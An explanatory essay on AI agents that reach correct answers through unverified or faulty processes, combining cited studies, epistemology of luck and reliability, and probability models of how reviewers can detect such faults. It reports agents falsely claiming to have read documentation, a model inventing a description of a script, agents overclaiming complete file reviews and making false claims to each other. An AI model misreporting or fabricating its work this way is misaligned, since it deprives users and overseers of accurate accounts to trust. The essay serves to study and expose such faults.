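# Correct answers reached without verification, and how review can expose the faulty process behind them

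## What an unverified correct answer is

An unverified correct answer is a true statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives without establishing that it is true. The model may have guessed, remembered something from its training, or invented the evidence it cites. A reviewer who checks only whether the statement is true will accept it, leaving the flaw in the model's process uncorrected. The same flaw can produce a false answer to another question.

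Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent whether a software library (a package of ready-made code) supports a certain option, such as retrying a failed download. The agent replies that it checked the documentation and that the library supports the option, but it never opened the documentation. The library does support the option, so a reviewer who looks up the fact approves the answer. The programmer then asks about a second library. The agent does the same thing, again claiming to have checked documentation it never opened, but this library lacks the option, so the answer is wrong.

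Mistakes like the second reply are common enough that researchers study them. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* that six models, most of them now old, used nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of their responses to programming tasks. Other errors are partly true. In *DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write software documentation, an agent stated that Helm 4, a tool for installing applications on server clusters, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading. That default holds for new installations, but applications first installed with Helm 3 keep the older method after an upgrade unless someone switches them, as the agent explained further down. Anyone who tested the agent's opening sentence on a new installation would have found it correct.

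### Models, agents and traces

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can generate, translate or summarise text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights. These weights hold whatever the model retains from its training documents, and it has no copies of the documents to consult. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

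*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act towards a goal with limited human input. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies instructions and tools. The two work in a loop. At each step, the model writes text, which may include a tool call (a request to search the web, open a file or run a program). The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads at the next step. The loop ends when the model submits its answer or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. The agent in the library case could have opened the documentation with a tool call but did not.

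The trace is the written record of the loop, and its two kinds of material deserve different amounts of trust. Software logs the tool calls and their results, so a complete log with no call that opens the documentation is good evidence that the agent never read it. The model writes the reasoning, and the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that visible reasoning may not faithfully represent the computation that produced the answer.

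The trace is also distinct from the state of the world after the agent has finished. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked". The agent can say this whether or not the reservation exists, so a test of the outcome would check the airline's database.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems. Most agent benchmarks report only whether each attempt passed or failed. Kirgis and colleagues object that this leaves out the actions and reasoning behind the result. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have understood the problem or copied the repair from the project's stored history.

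### Four combinations of answer and process

The process behind an answer consists of the evidence the model consulted, the steps it took and the checks it made. A process fault is a missing check, an invalid step or an invented observation, whether or not the answer is correct. An answer can be correct or incorrect and its process sound or faulty, which gives four combinations.

| | Sound process | Faulty process |
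|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | The agent reads the current documentation, finds the option and reports it. | The agent reads nothing and says the option exists. It does. |
| **False answer** | The agent reads the official documentation correctly, but the page is out of date. | The agent reads nothing and says the option exists. It does not. |

An accidentally correct claim is a true answer produced by a faulty process. An outcome check compares the final answer with the truth, an answer key or a test, so it can separate the table's upper row (correct answers) from its lower row (wrong answers), but not its columns (sound and faulty processes). It passes a correct answer whether or not the agent read the page, and it fails a wrong one whether the agent read nothing or carefully read an outdated page.

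*Context-as-AI-Service* (2026) describes an outdated page of this sort, in a software kit whose documentation for one method still referred to another method by its old name. An agent that read that documentation carefully would still have passed on the wrong name. Other cases are harder to classify. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an assistant searched an archive, received 20 results for the year 1920, and answered that the archive held exactly 20 documents from that year. A second model, assigned to check the answer against the search output, accepted it. The tool's wording left out information that a clearer version disclosed, and with the clearer wording agents overclaimed much less in all but one family of test cases. The assistant did search, but 20 results do not establish a total of 20 unless the tool returns everything it finds, so the fault lies partly with the assistant and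 partly with the tool.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, set up a controlled version of the library case. The model received a small table with one decisive value missing. Bronder told it that missing meant unknown and that a single tool call would reveal the value. Each table had two versions that looked identical to the model, so an answer given without the call was right in one and wrong in the other. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B gave 21 such answers, of which 11 were right and 10 wrong. Bronder's program could identify all 21 without knowing which were right. It tried each possible value in the gap and checked whether the correct answer changed. If it did, the model could not yet have known the answer.

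Written reasoning can also be checked separately from the answer it reaches. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled solutions to difficult physics questions twice, once for the final answer and once for the first false step. Of the 237 solutions, 24 had a correct answer but an error in the reasoning.

### Five routes to an unverified correct answer

The agent in the library case may have guessed. Its question had two possible answers, and an agent that always says yes will be right whenever the library supports the option it is asked about. Guessing is less likely to succeed when many answers are possible. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models very rarely combined a correct answer with invalid reasoning on a set of mathematics problems, but often did so when they only had to pick the better of two responses.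 A guess can also sound confident. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

An answer recalled from training differs from a guess because it has a source. The model's training data may have included the library's documentation, and the model may reproduce its content correctly. The trace does not show this, because the training took place months or years before the question. The answer also does not show whether the library has changed since then.

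A model can also invent an observation or a source. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts a session in which the model Claude Fable 5 helped a researcher with a paper. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but it also invented a description of what one of the project's scripts did and presented it in the same confident tone. The researcher noticed inconsistencies in the model's account of the experiment, challenged them, and checked the source documents instead of trusting its assurances. The model then admitted that it had made the description up. If the description had happened to match the script, there might have been no inconsistency to notice.

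Fabrication is a better term here than hallucination, the usual word for such inventions. A fabrication is a specific claim, source, observation or action that a model presents as found or done when it was not, whether the content is true or false. Hallucination is a poor fit for inventions that turn out to be true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as factual, and a true invention is not inaccurate. The textbook definition that Miranda-Pena and colleagues adopt, a response unfaithful to the facts of the world, has the same problem.

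An invalid derivation reaches the right answer by steps that do not support it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong. Models make comparable errors over much longer chains of reasoning, where one mistake can cancel another. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that while correct reasoning often implies a correct answer, flawed reasoning does not imply a wrong one. In the library case, an agent might find the option in the documentation of a related package and conclude that this library must have it too.

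Finally, a model can report a check that it never made. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call this overclaiming. An agent overclaims when its final response reports work that its trace shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition applies whether or not the delivered work is correct, and it requires no judgement about whether the agent intended to deceive. A false report does not produce an answer, so the agent that claimed to have read the documentation must have guessed, remembered or inferred that the option existed.

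False reports and invented observations misinform the reader about the process because they describe events that did not happen. Guesses and recollections only omit a check, as long as the model does not present them as findings. An agent that replies "I believe so, but I have not looked" has not verified anything, but the programmer knows that. An invalid derivation misrepresents how much its steps prove, but it shows those steps, so a competent reader can find the bad one.

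Skipping a check can also mislead a reader who asked for one. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. When an agent had not opened every file, the researchers recorded whether it admitted the gap, did not mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. They classed the last two as misleading.

### Unverified and unreliable

An unverified answer can carry little risk. A model that has seen a popular library's main functions described thousands of times in training may recall them correctly nearly every time, so checking the documentation would add little. Bronder likewise allows that another tool call can waste time or introduce risk when the information already in view is enough to answer the question.

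Checks can also go wrong when an agent misreports a source or consults the wrong one. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that opened the page of a research paper whose summary gave an improvement of 2.8% on a measure of image captioning, but reported 6.2%. In the simulated marketplace of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made false claims about goods they had transferred to one another. They had looked at an inventory immediately before making 51.4% of these false claims, compared with 15.9% of the true ones. An inventory lists current stock, so it can't show whether a particular transfer took place last week.

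"Verified" describes how an answer was produced, and "reliable" describes how often answers produced that way are true. The two often go together, since an agent that reads the documentation will usually answer no when the option is missing. An agent that relies on memory may do as well on famous libraries but badly on obscure ones, and its replies may look the same in both cases. A programmer who knows that the agent relied on memory can decide whether the library is famous enough to trust the answer. If the agent falsely reports a check, the programmer can't make that decision, even when the agent would have recalled the fact correctly every time.

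The library case raises two questions. Why does the fault stay hidden after a reviewer confirms that the reply is true, and why can it remain hidden as more correct replies accumulate? And what kind of review would expose it? The trace would be enough in this case, because the agent claimed to have read a page and the log shows no call that opened it. If an agent guesses without making such a claim, the reviewer has no false report to catch and needs a different test, such as changing the documentation to see whether the agent's answer changes too.

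## Whether the method matters when the answer is right

A woman glances at a clock that shows noon and concludes that it is noon. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The philosopher Bertrand Russell published this case in 1948. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it to illustrate the view, which nearly all philosophers of knowledge have held, that being right by luck is not knowledge. Had the woman looked ten minutes later, the same clock would have misled her. Checking her answer against a working clock would confirm it without revealing that her clock had stopped.

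Unlike the agent that never opened the documentation, the woman did consult a clock, which is usually a good source. Until 1963 most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) held that knowledge is justified true belief, and her belief is both true and justified. Edmund Gettier then published two counterexamples. *Epistemic Luck*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and gave Smith a lift in a Ford that morning. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but the inference is valid because an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is true. In fact Jones has sold the Ford and is driving a rental car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith therefore has a justified true belief,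 reached by valid reasoning, yet almost everyone who considers the case agrees that Smith does not know.

An AI agent could be in Smith's position if it opens the documentation for version 3 of a library when the programmer uses version 2. Version 3 has the option, the agent reports it, and version 2 happens to have it too. The agent did open a page, so its report matches the log. To find the fault, a reviewer would have to notice the version number.

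Requiring that knowledge not rest on any false belief, such as Smith's belief about the Ford, does not solve the problem. The rule is too strict because Smith would know that the either-or statement was true if he were sitting in a Barcelona café with Brown, whatever had happened to the Ford. Likewise, a false step in an agent's trace does not ruin an answer that other evidence in the trace establishes. The rule is also too weak, because someone who relies only on true beliefs can still be right by luck. In a case from Brian Skyrms (1967), Pete strikes a match of a brand that has always lit before, and it lights, but this match was defective and a freak burst of radiation set it off.

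### Luck, sensitivity and safety

Mylan Engel (1992) called the kind of luck in these cases veritic luck. A belief is veritically lucky if, given the person's evidence, it is true only by luck. Luck in getting the evidence does not prevent knowledge. A bank teller who sees a robber's face when his mask slips is lucky to have seen it, but knows whose face it was. An agent that finds the right documentation page through a clumsy search is in the same position.

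Duncan Pritchard restated veritic luck in terms of possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. A true belief is veritically lucky if it is false in nearly all the nearby worlds (those that differ little from the actual one) where the person forms it in the same way. These definitions apply to beliefs, and it is contested whether a language model has any. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) avoids the question by applying such terms to a model's outputs according to how they function, without making claims about inner experience. For the library agent, "asserts" can simply replace "believes" in the definitions.

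Two conditions on knowledge are meant to exclude veritic luck. Robert Nozick (1981) proposed sensitivity, which requires that the person would not have believed the claim by the same method if it had been false. Suppose the agent invents a quotation from the documentation, "Failed downloads can be retried", and the library does in fact retry them. The agent's claim is insensitive because nothing it did depended on the library, so it could have invented the same quotation even if the library had lacked the option. If the option had been missing, an agent that read an accurate page would not have found it there and would have answered differently. Researchers can test for sensitivity by changing the evidence and asking again.

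An agent may correctly answer from memory that a library has an option. Whether it would have answered differently if the option were missing depends on why it was missing. If the library had never had the option, the model's training documents would not have described it, and the agent might well have answered no. If the developers had removed it last week, the agent would still have answered yes.

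Sensitivity is also too strict a requirement, because some beliefs that lack it are still knowledge. In Jonathan Vogel's example, 72 golfers play a very hard hole in the first round of a tournament. Anyone can know beforehand that not all 72 will make a hole-in-one there. But the same person would still believe this if all 72 were going to make one.

Safety, which Timothy Williamson, Ernest Sosa and Pritchard defend in different versions, requires that the person could not easily have been wrong. The belief of the woman with the stopped clock is unsafe because she could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later and got the time wrong. Alvin Goldman's example of a faulty thermometer shows how safety differs from sensitivity. Mary's thermometer happens to show her true temperature, 38°C. In the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no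 belief, so her actual belief counts as sensitive. In another nearby world she reads the thermometer and gets a wrong result, so her belief is not safe.

Whether the invented sentence about the library is safe depends on which cases count as similar. If the library has had the option for ten years and its developers never thought of removing it, the claim is true in every nearby world, so the agent could not easily have been wrong about this library even though it made the sentence up. Avram Hiller and Ram Neta (2007) raised this problem with a variation on Gettier's case. Smith infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so the statement could not easily have been false, but Smith knows nothing about Brown's talent and is right only by luck. The natural remedy is to count the agent's errors on similar questions too, such as its wrong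 answer about the second library.

Mathematics requires that wider comparison. The equation 42 × 17 = 714 is a necessary truth, meaning it is true in every possible world. Nozick conceded that his condition, which concerns what the person would have believed if the claim were false, cannot apply to necessary truths because there is no world in which they are false. Sosa's version of safety has the opposite defect. It requires only that the person could not easily have believed this same claim falsely. Nobody can believe a necessary truth falsely, so every belief in one passes, however the person came by it.

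The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin lands on the true equation but could as easily have landed on the false one. Williamson and Pritchard both consider the resulting belief unsafe, because their versions of the safety condition also cover other claims that the same method might have produced. The pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 fails in the same way, because the method gives wrong answers for other fractions. When a model answers a mathematics problem correctly, the useful question is therefore how well its method works on other problems.

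### Which process to judge

In 1979, Goldman proposed process reliabilism, a theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists perception, memory and good reasoning among the reliable processes, and guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation among the unreliable ones. Goldman left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, though it must be well above one half.

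Reliabilism suits AI models because it does not require them to have reasons or to be able to state them, but critics dislike it for this same feature. Laurence BonJour (1980) imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power and finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to count this belief as justified, and most people feel that it is not. A model that recalls a popular library's options almost perfectly, but can't point to any evidence for them, resembles Norman. Unlike Norman, a programmer who has measured how well the model recalls such facts has evidence that the power being trusted is reliable.

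To measure reliability, one must first decide which process to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent answers 1,000 questions about software libraries. It opens the documentation for 900 of them and gets 882 right. It answers the other 100 without looking and gets 60 right. Then it says, without looking, that a certain library can retry failed downloads, which is true. Several descriptions fit the process behind that answer:

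| Description of the process | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| This model answering | 942 of 1,000 | 94.2% |
| This model answering without looking | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| This model answering without looking, about a famous library | 48 of 50 | 96% |
| This model answering without looking, about an obscure library | 12 of 50 | 24% |

Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998) illustrated it with Smith, who sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near his house. His process could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different reliability. The theory can't be applied to his belief until someone chooses one.

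Some replies draw on psychology. A description such as "forming a belief while wearing green socks" is irrelevant because the socks play no part in causing the belief. Jack Lyons (2019) proposes describing the full information-processing procedure that produced the belief and the conditions that affect how it works, such as the lighting. Another approach starts from how people ordinarily describe belief formation. Martin Jönsson (2013) showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them, and the viewers largely agreed on which verbs to use. Juan Comesaña (2006) answers that rival theories face the same difficulty, since they must all explain what it is for a belief to be based on particular evidence.

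For AI agents, the psychological reply gives a usable rule. Opening the documentation can change the answer, so a description of the process that leaves out whether the agent opened it omits a cause. How well known the library is also matters when the agent relies on memory. But the description can become too narrow. "This model answering this very question on this occasion" has a reliability of 100% if the answer was right and 0% if it was wrong, so judging the process at that level only checks the outcome.

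Which figure to use also depends on what the reviewer can find out. A manager deciding whether to buy the agent may reasonably use 94.2%. A programmer who sees in the log that the agent opened nothing should use 60%, or a more specific figure if they know how popular the library is. If the agent falsely reports that it looked, the programmer will use 98%, the figure for answers the agent actually looked up.

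### The swamping problem

All this assumes that a sound process is worth having even when the answer is right. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way. Linda Zagzebski (2003) pressed the point against reliabilism with a cup of espresso. If the espresso tastes good, it tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the argument in three lines:

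1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is already true, its reliable origin adds nothing to its value.
3. Therefore knowledge is worth no more than a true belief from an unreliable source.

Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. The second line depends on a further assumption, that true belief is all that matters in inquiry. A programmer who needed one fact about a library and got it may see nothing wrong with that assumption, since the code works and would work no better if the agent had read the page.

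Goldman and Olsson leave the espresso as it is and compare the drinkers' situations. Someone whose good cup came from a reliable machine, and who still has the machine, is more likely to get a good cup tomorrow than someone whose bad machine happened to make one good cup. In the same way, a person who has reached a true belief by a reliable process is more likely to reach further true beliefs of a similar kind. In symbols:

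P(F | K) > P(F | T)

Here F stands for further true beliefs of a similar kind, K for a true belief from a reliable process, and T for a true belief from an unreliable one. The vertical bar means "given".

Their example is a driver who must choose correctly at two forks to reach Larissa on time and relies on a navigation system. The system gives the right direction at the first fork, either because it is reliable or by chance. The driver's belief about the first fork is true either way, but the chance of choosing correctly at the next fork might be, for example, 95% with a reliable system and 50% with an unreliable one. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, compares the extra value to that of a good medical test result, which is welcome because it indicates health without causing it.

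The advantage depends on four facts about the world:

- similar problems tend to come up again (non-uniqueness);
- the method tends to remain available (cross-temporal access);
- people tend to reuse a method that has caused no trouble (learning);
- a method that is reliable in one situation tends to be reliable in similar ones (generality, which has nothing to do with the generality problem).

Goldman and Olsson say that these conditions normally hold. *Epistemic Value*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives exceptions, such as a question that will never arise again or a person on their deathbed. A programmer who asks an agent one question and never uses it again is another. Most people who use coding agents ask them similar questions every week, and many people use the same model, so the conditions usually hold for AI.

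The learning condition applies to bad methods as well as good ones. Olsson uses this to answer Joachim Horvath, who objected that someone who asks an unreliable witness still has good eyesight to use next time. Olsson replies that a person who asked the witness once without trouble is likely to do so again. He adds that a false belief is more likely to lead to an unpleasant surprise, such as a dead-end street, which makes people less inclined to reuse the method. A lucky true belief brings no such surprise, so the programmer whose agent invented a true sentence has no reason to stop relying on the agent. How much a long run of such successes should reassure the programmer is a matter of probability.

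Isaac Levi objected that inquirers attach no value now to true beliefs they might gain later. Olsson answers with the example of a traveller who faces three junctions on the way to Larissa. A local man recommends the right-hand road, which is correct, and offers to come along as a guide. A friend tells the traveller that the man was only guessing. The traveller has no complaint about the first junction but would surely hesitate to rely on this guide at the other two. A reviewer who finds that an agent's correct answer was a guess gives the programmer the same sort of warning.

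Jäger (2011), in *Reliability and Future True Belief*, offers a case that seems to contradict the claim that a reliable start makes later success more likely. In one version, a driver uses a generally reliable navigation system at five crossroads, and it is right at the first two and wrong at the other three. In the other version, the driver guesses correctly at the first two, then buys an excellent system and gets the remaining three right, so the driver does better after starting with guesses.

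Olsson and Martin Jönsson reply that the driver's switch from guessing to the new system is unprovoked and so breaks the learning condition. They concede that a revised example could satisfy all four conditions, but say that rare cases do not refute a statistical claim. Jäger answers that the switch is sensible, because any reasonable adult knows that guessing is unreliable. A hiker who once guessed the right trail after losing the map will still take a map next time. He adds that nobody has collected the statistics needed to support such a claim, and that Goldman and Olsson claimed an advantage in every case that meets their conditions. He grants that their conclusion would follow if their premises were true, but in a separate paper he and Davis question that too.

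Jäger also objects that people seem to reuse methods because they believe them to be reliable, whereas reliabilists say that knowledge does not require understanding how one acquired it. Olsson maintains that people can use a method without reflection, the way a cat uses its teeth to clean its claws.

Jäger's counterexample refutes the claim that reliable methods always do better when people reuse them, but a reviewer needs only the weaker claim that they usually do. More important for AI, the hiker switches to a map after recognizing that the earlier choice was a guess. The programmer who reads "I checked the documentation" does not know that the answer was a guess, and so has no reason to switch methods.

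### Verified results and right reasons

Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a similar disagreement. Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the essayist that the aim is to build models that solve problems that matter and speed up science. He finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain away their successes. The essayist summarizes this view as being willing to accept the models with their idiosyncrasies and "just verify the results".

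Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, wants AI systems to reach "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise people cannot trust them. But when asked how much it matters whether anyone can validate the processes inside these models, she said it depends, and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold relies on complex statistical associations that nobody has spelled out, but it is still useful.

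Bubeck's position is strongest where an answer can be conclusively verified. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. A correct proof is no less correct if the model found it by an odd route. However, a mathematician who verifies a proof checks every step that supports the conclusion. If the same model had only answered "true" and the answer had matched a key, there would have been no supporting steps to check.

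Verification is also worth less when it repeats the original task. To verify the library agent's answer, the programmer has to open the documentation, which was supposed to be the agent's job. Someone who did this every time would be safe from answers the agent made up but would gain little from using it. People save work by accepting some answers unchecked, and then they depend on the method, as the driver does at the second fork. Mitchell's concern about trust is closest to Goldman and Olsson's argument here. In the same essay, Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, takes a more plainly reliabilist view. He wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

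Chacón Sartori's experiments test how closely a model's successes are linked to correct reasons. In one of them, a language model tried to make programs run faster by choosing among 12 instructions to a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine code. In each of ten rounds, the model picked a change, explained why it should help, and then received measurements. Its changes improved performance 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. For one program, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else had produced the gain.

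Chacón Sartori reads this as epistemic luck. The recommendation happened to be correct despite the faulty explanation, much as Smith's belief happened to be true even though the Ford had been sold. He cautions that the matching of explanations to measurements is uncertain by 10 to 15 percentage points, and that he studied only two kinds of task. In the other task, tuning the training of neural networks, the pattern reversed, with 90% of the explanations holding up and 60% of the actions succeeding. He concludes that success and correct explanation can each occur without the other, but leaves open how often this happens.

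The compiler results may owe less to luck than he suggests. He says himself that the model succeeded because its training had given it sound rules of thumb about compilers. If those rules work for most programs, the model's choices are reliable and only its explanations are faulty. Comparing its choices with instructions chosen at random would help to separate skill from luck. In either case, a programmer who has timed the program and found it faster can keep the improvement. The danger is that the programmer will believe the model's explanation and make the same change to another program because that program suffers from cache misses.

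## Why a run of correct answers reveals little about the method

A programmer who has received twenty correct answers from an agent and no wrong ones has some evidence that the agent works properly. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the agent would have been right without checking anything.

Suppose an agent writes reports about software libraries, and a reviewer checks the claims in them one at a time. The agent fabricates a share f of its claims. A fabricated claim happens to be true with probability t, and all the other claims are true. A claim can then be false only if the agent made it up (probability f) and the invention was wrong (probability 1 − t). Multiplying the two gives the share of claims that an outcome check can catch:

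visible error rate = f(1 − t)

With f = 0.10 and t = 0.90, a batch of 1,000 claims contains on average 900 supported claims, 90 true fabrications and 10 false ones. A reviewer who looks up every fact finds the 10 false claims and reports an error rate of 1%, although the agent made up 10% of its claims. t could be as high as 0.90 because a model tends to make up what its training makes probable, and probable statements about software are often true.

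By the same formula, an error rate can fall without the process improving. If a newer model fabricates half its claims but 99% of those are true, its visible error rate is 0.5%. It fabricates five times as many claims as the first model, yet its visible error rate is half as high.

### How many claims a reviewer has to check

Most reviewers check only a sample. If 1% of claims are false, a sample of 20 has a 0.99²⁰, or 82%, chance of containing no false claims. Suppose a second reviewer traces each claim to its origin, ignoring whether it is true, and never makes a mistake. If 10% of claims are fabricated, this reviewer has a 1 − 0.90²⁰, or 88%, chance of finding at least one fabrication in 20 claims.

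| | Checking truth | Checking origin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one claim exposes the fault | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one case in 20 claims | 18% | 88% |
| Claims needed for a 95% chance of one case | 299 | 29 |

The last row gives the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where p is the figure in the first row. If the fabrications were true 99% of the time, the first reviewer would need 2,995 claims, while the second would still need 29. Twenty correct claims can't rule out even the worst case, an agent that made up every claim, because with t still at 0.90 that agent would get all twenty right 12% of the time.

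No real check of origins is perfect. One that catches half of the fabrications exposes the fault in 5% of claims, so reviewers need to check 59 claims for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. An imperfect check of origins still finds more cases per claim than a perfect outcome check as long as it catches more than 1 − t of the fabrications, which is 10% here. Reviewers can estimate the share it catches with planted faults, which are errors inserted on purpose. Tracing a claim may take longer than looking up whether it is true, but in this example a perfect check of origins could take ten times as long per claim before it lost its advantage.

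The formula also assumes that supported claims are always true, but documentation is sometimes out of date. If 1% of supported claims were false for that reason, the visible error rate would rise from 1% to 1.9%, and nearly half of the errors would come from outdated documentation. A reviewer who found a false claim would have to check the trace to learn whether it was fabricated or based on an outdated source.

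### What each correct answer adds

The programmer in the first paragraph wants to know whether the agent's process is sound but does not know f or t. The programmer can estimate this by assuming some starting figures and applying Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a sound process is right 99% of the time and a faulty one 90%, and the programmer initially considers the two equally likely. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that the process is faulty by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. After 10 correct answers in a row, the odds have fallen from 1 to 0.39, a probability of 0.28. After 20, the probability is 0.13, so about one in eight programmers with this record would be relying on a faulty process.

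A wrong answer is far more informative than a correct one. It multiplies the odds that the process is faulty by 0.10/0.01, or 10, and it takes about 24 correct answers to bring the odds back down. But the faulty process gives a wrong answer to only one question in ten on average, so the programmer may wait some time to see one.

The accuracies of the sound and faulty processes may also be closer. The table gives the probability that a process is faulty after a run of correct answers, assuming a sound process is right 99% of the time.

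| Accuracy of the faulty process | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 95% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 98% | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A long run of correct answers is evidence against a process that is often wrong. Fifty correct answers nearly rule out the process that is right 90% of the time. For the 98% process, lowering its probability to 0.05 would take about 290 correct answers, and even a sound process would produce a run that long only about one time in twenty. If both processes were right 99% of the time, no number of correct answers would distinguish them. If the agent's memory of famous libraries were more accurate than their documentation, each correct answer would make it slightly more likely that the agent had not checked the documentation.

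The programmer's initial suspicion matters as much as the run of correct answers. Using the first row of the table, 20 correct answers would lower a 10% suspicion to 1.6%, but a 90% suspicion only to 57%. The programmer has to base the starting figure on something other than those answers, such as a log of what the agent opened on earlier jobs.

### When the questions change

The value of t depends on the questions as well as the agent. Suppose the programmer moves to a project that uses obscure libraries, where the agent's inventions are true only half the time. With f still at 0.10, the visible error rate rises fivefold to 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, although the agent makes up the same share of claims as before. The chance that 20 claims include no false one drops from 0.82 to 0.36.

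The agent's method was faulty all along, but the old questions did not expose this. Someone who watched only the error rate would probably conclude that the agent had got worse, and might look for the cause in a recent software update. An agent that reads the documentation would do about as well on the new project as on the old one. Goldman and Olsson claim that reliable processes have this kind of advantage in later use.

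The figures also assume that claims are independent, so that knowing the origin and truth of one claim doesn't help predict those of the next. Agents can easily break this assumption. For example, an agent might write ten claims about each library from a single page of documentation, but skip one page in ten and make up all ten claims by guessing which version of the library is in use. Those ten claims are then all true or all false, depending on whether the guess is right. The average error rate is still 1%, but 20 claims about two libraries amount to only two independent observations. The chance of seeing no error rises from 0.82 to 0.98, and the chance that a perfect check of origins finds a fabrication falls from 0.88 to 0.19.

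A reviewer can recover most of the information lost to clustering by taking one claim from each of many reports instead of reading a few reports in full. Clustering also affects the Bayesian calculation. In the extreme case where twenty answers are either all correct or all wrong, they count as one answer, and the probability of a faulty process falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. Users may also see a long run of correct answers and then ten errors at once.

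### Coincidental correctness in software

Software testers face the same problem. A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks only whether the output matches the expected one. Suppose a programmer means to write code that squares a number but writes code that doubles it. A test with the input 2 passes because the code returns 4, but a test with 3 fails because it returns 6 instead of 9. The code is right for 0 and 2 and wrong for every other number, so a tester who happened to choose only those two inputs would approve it.

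Testers call this coincidental correctness. Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, define it as a defective program producing the correct output even though the run exercised the defect. They warn that it makes programs look more reliable than they are, because a change to an unrelated part of the code may expose the hidden defect.

Voas (1992), in *PIE*, presented a technique for estimating three probabilities, which correspond to the three things that must happen before a fault causes a visible failure:

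1. Execution: the program runs the faulty code.
2. Infection: the faulty code corrupts the program's state, which is the set of values it holds at that moment.
3. Propagation: the corrupted state changes the output.

The chance of a visible failure is the product of the three steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. When the doubling code receives 2, the program executes the fault, but 4 is the right value, so nothing is corrupt. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that can stop at the third step. A line of code triples a number when it should add 2, and the next step keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 5, the faulty line produces 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is correct. For an input of 4, it produces 12 instead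 of 6, which leave remainders of 0 and 2, so the test fails.

The visible error rate f(1 − t) has a similar structure. Making up a claim is like executing the fault, and the claim being false is like corrupting the state. The formula has no third factor because it counts every claim as an output. If a claim is only a step towards the agent's final answer, the rate must be multiplied by the chance that a false step changes that answer. If that chance is one half, the 1% in the earlier example becomes 0.5%.

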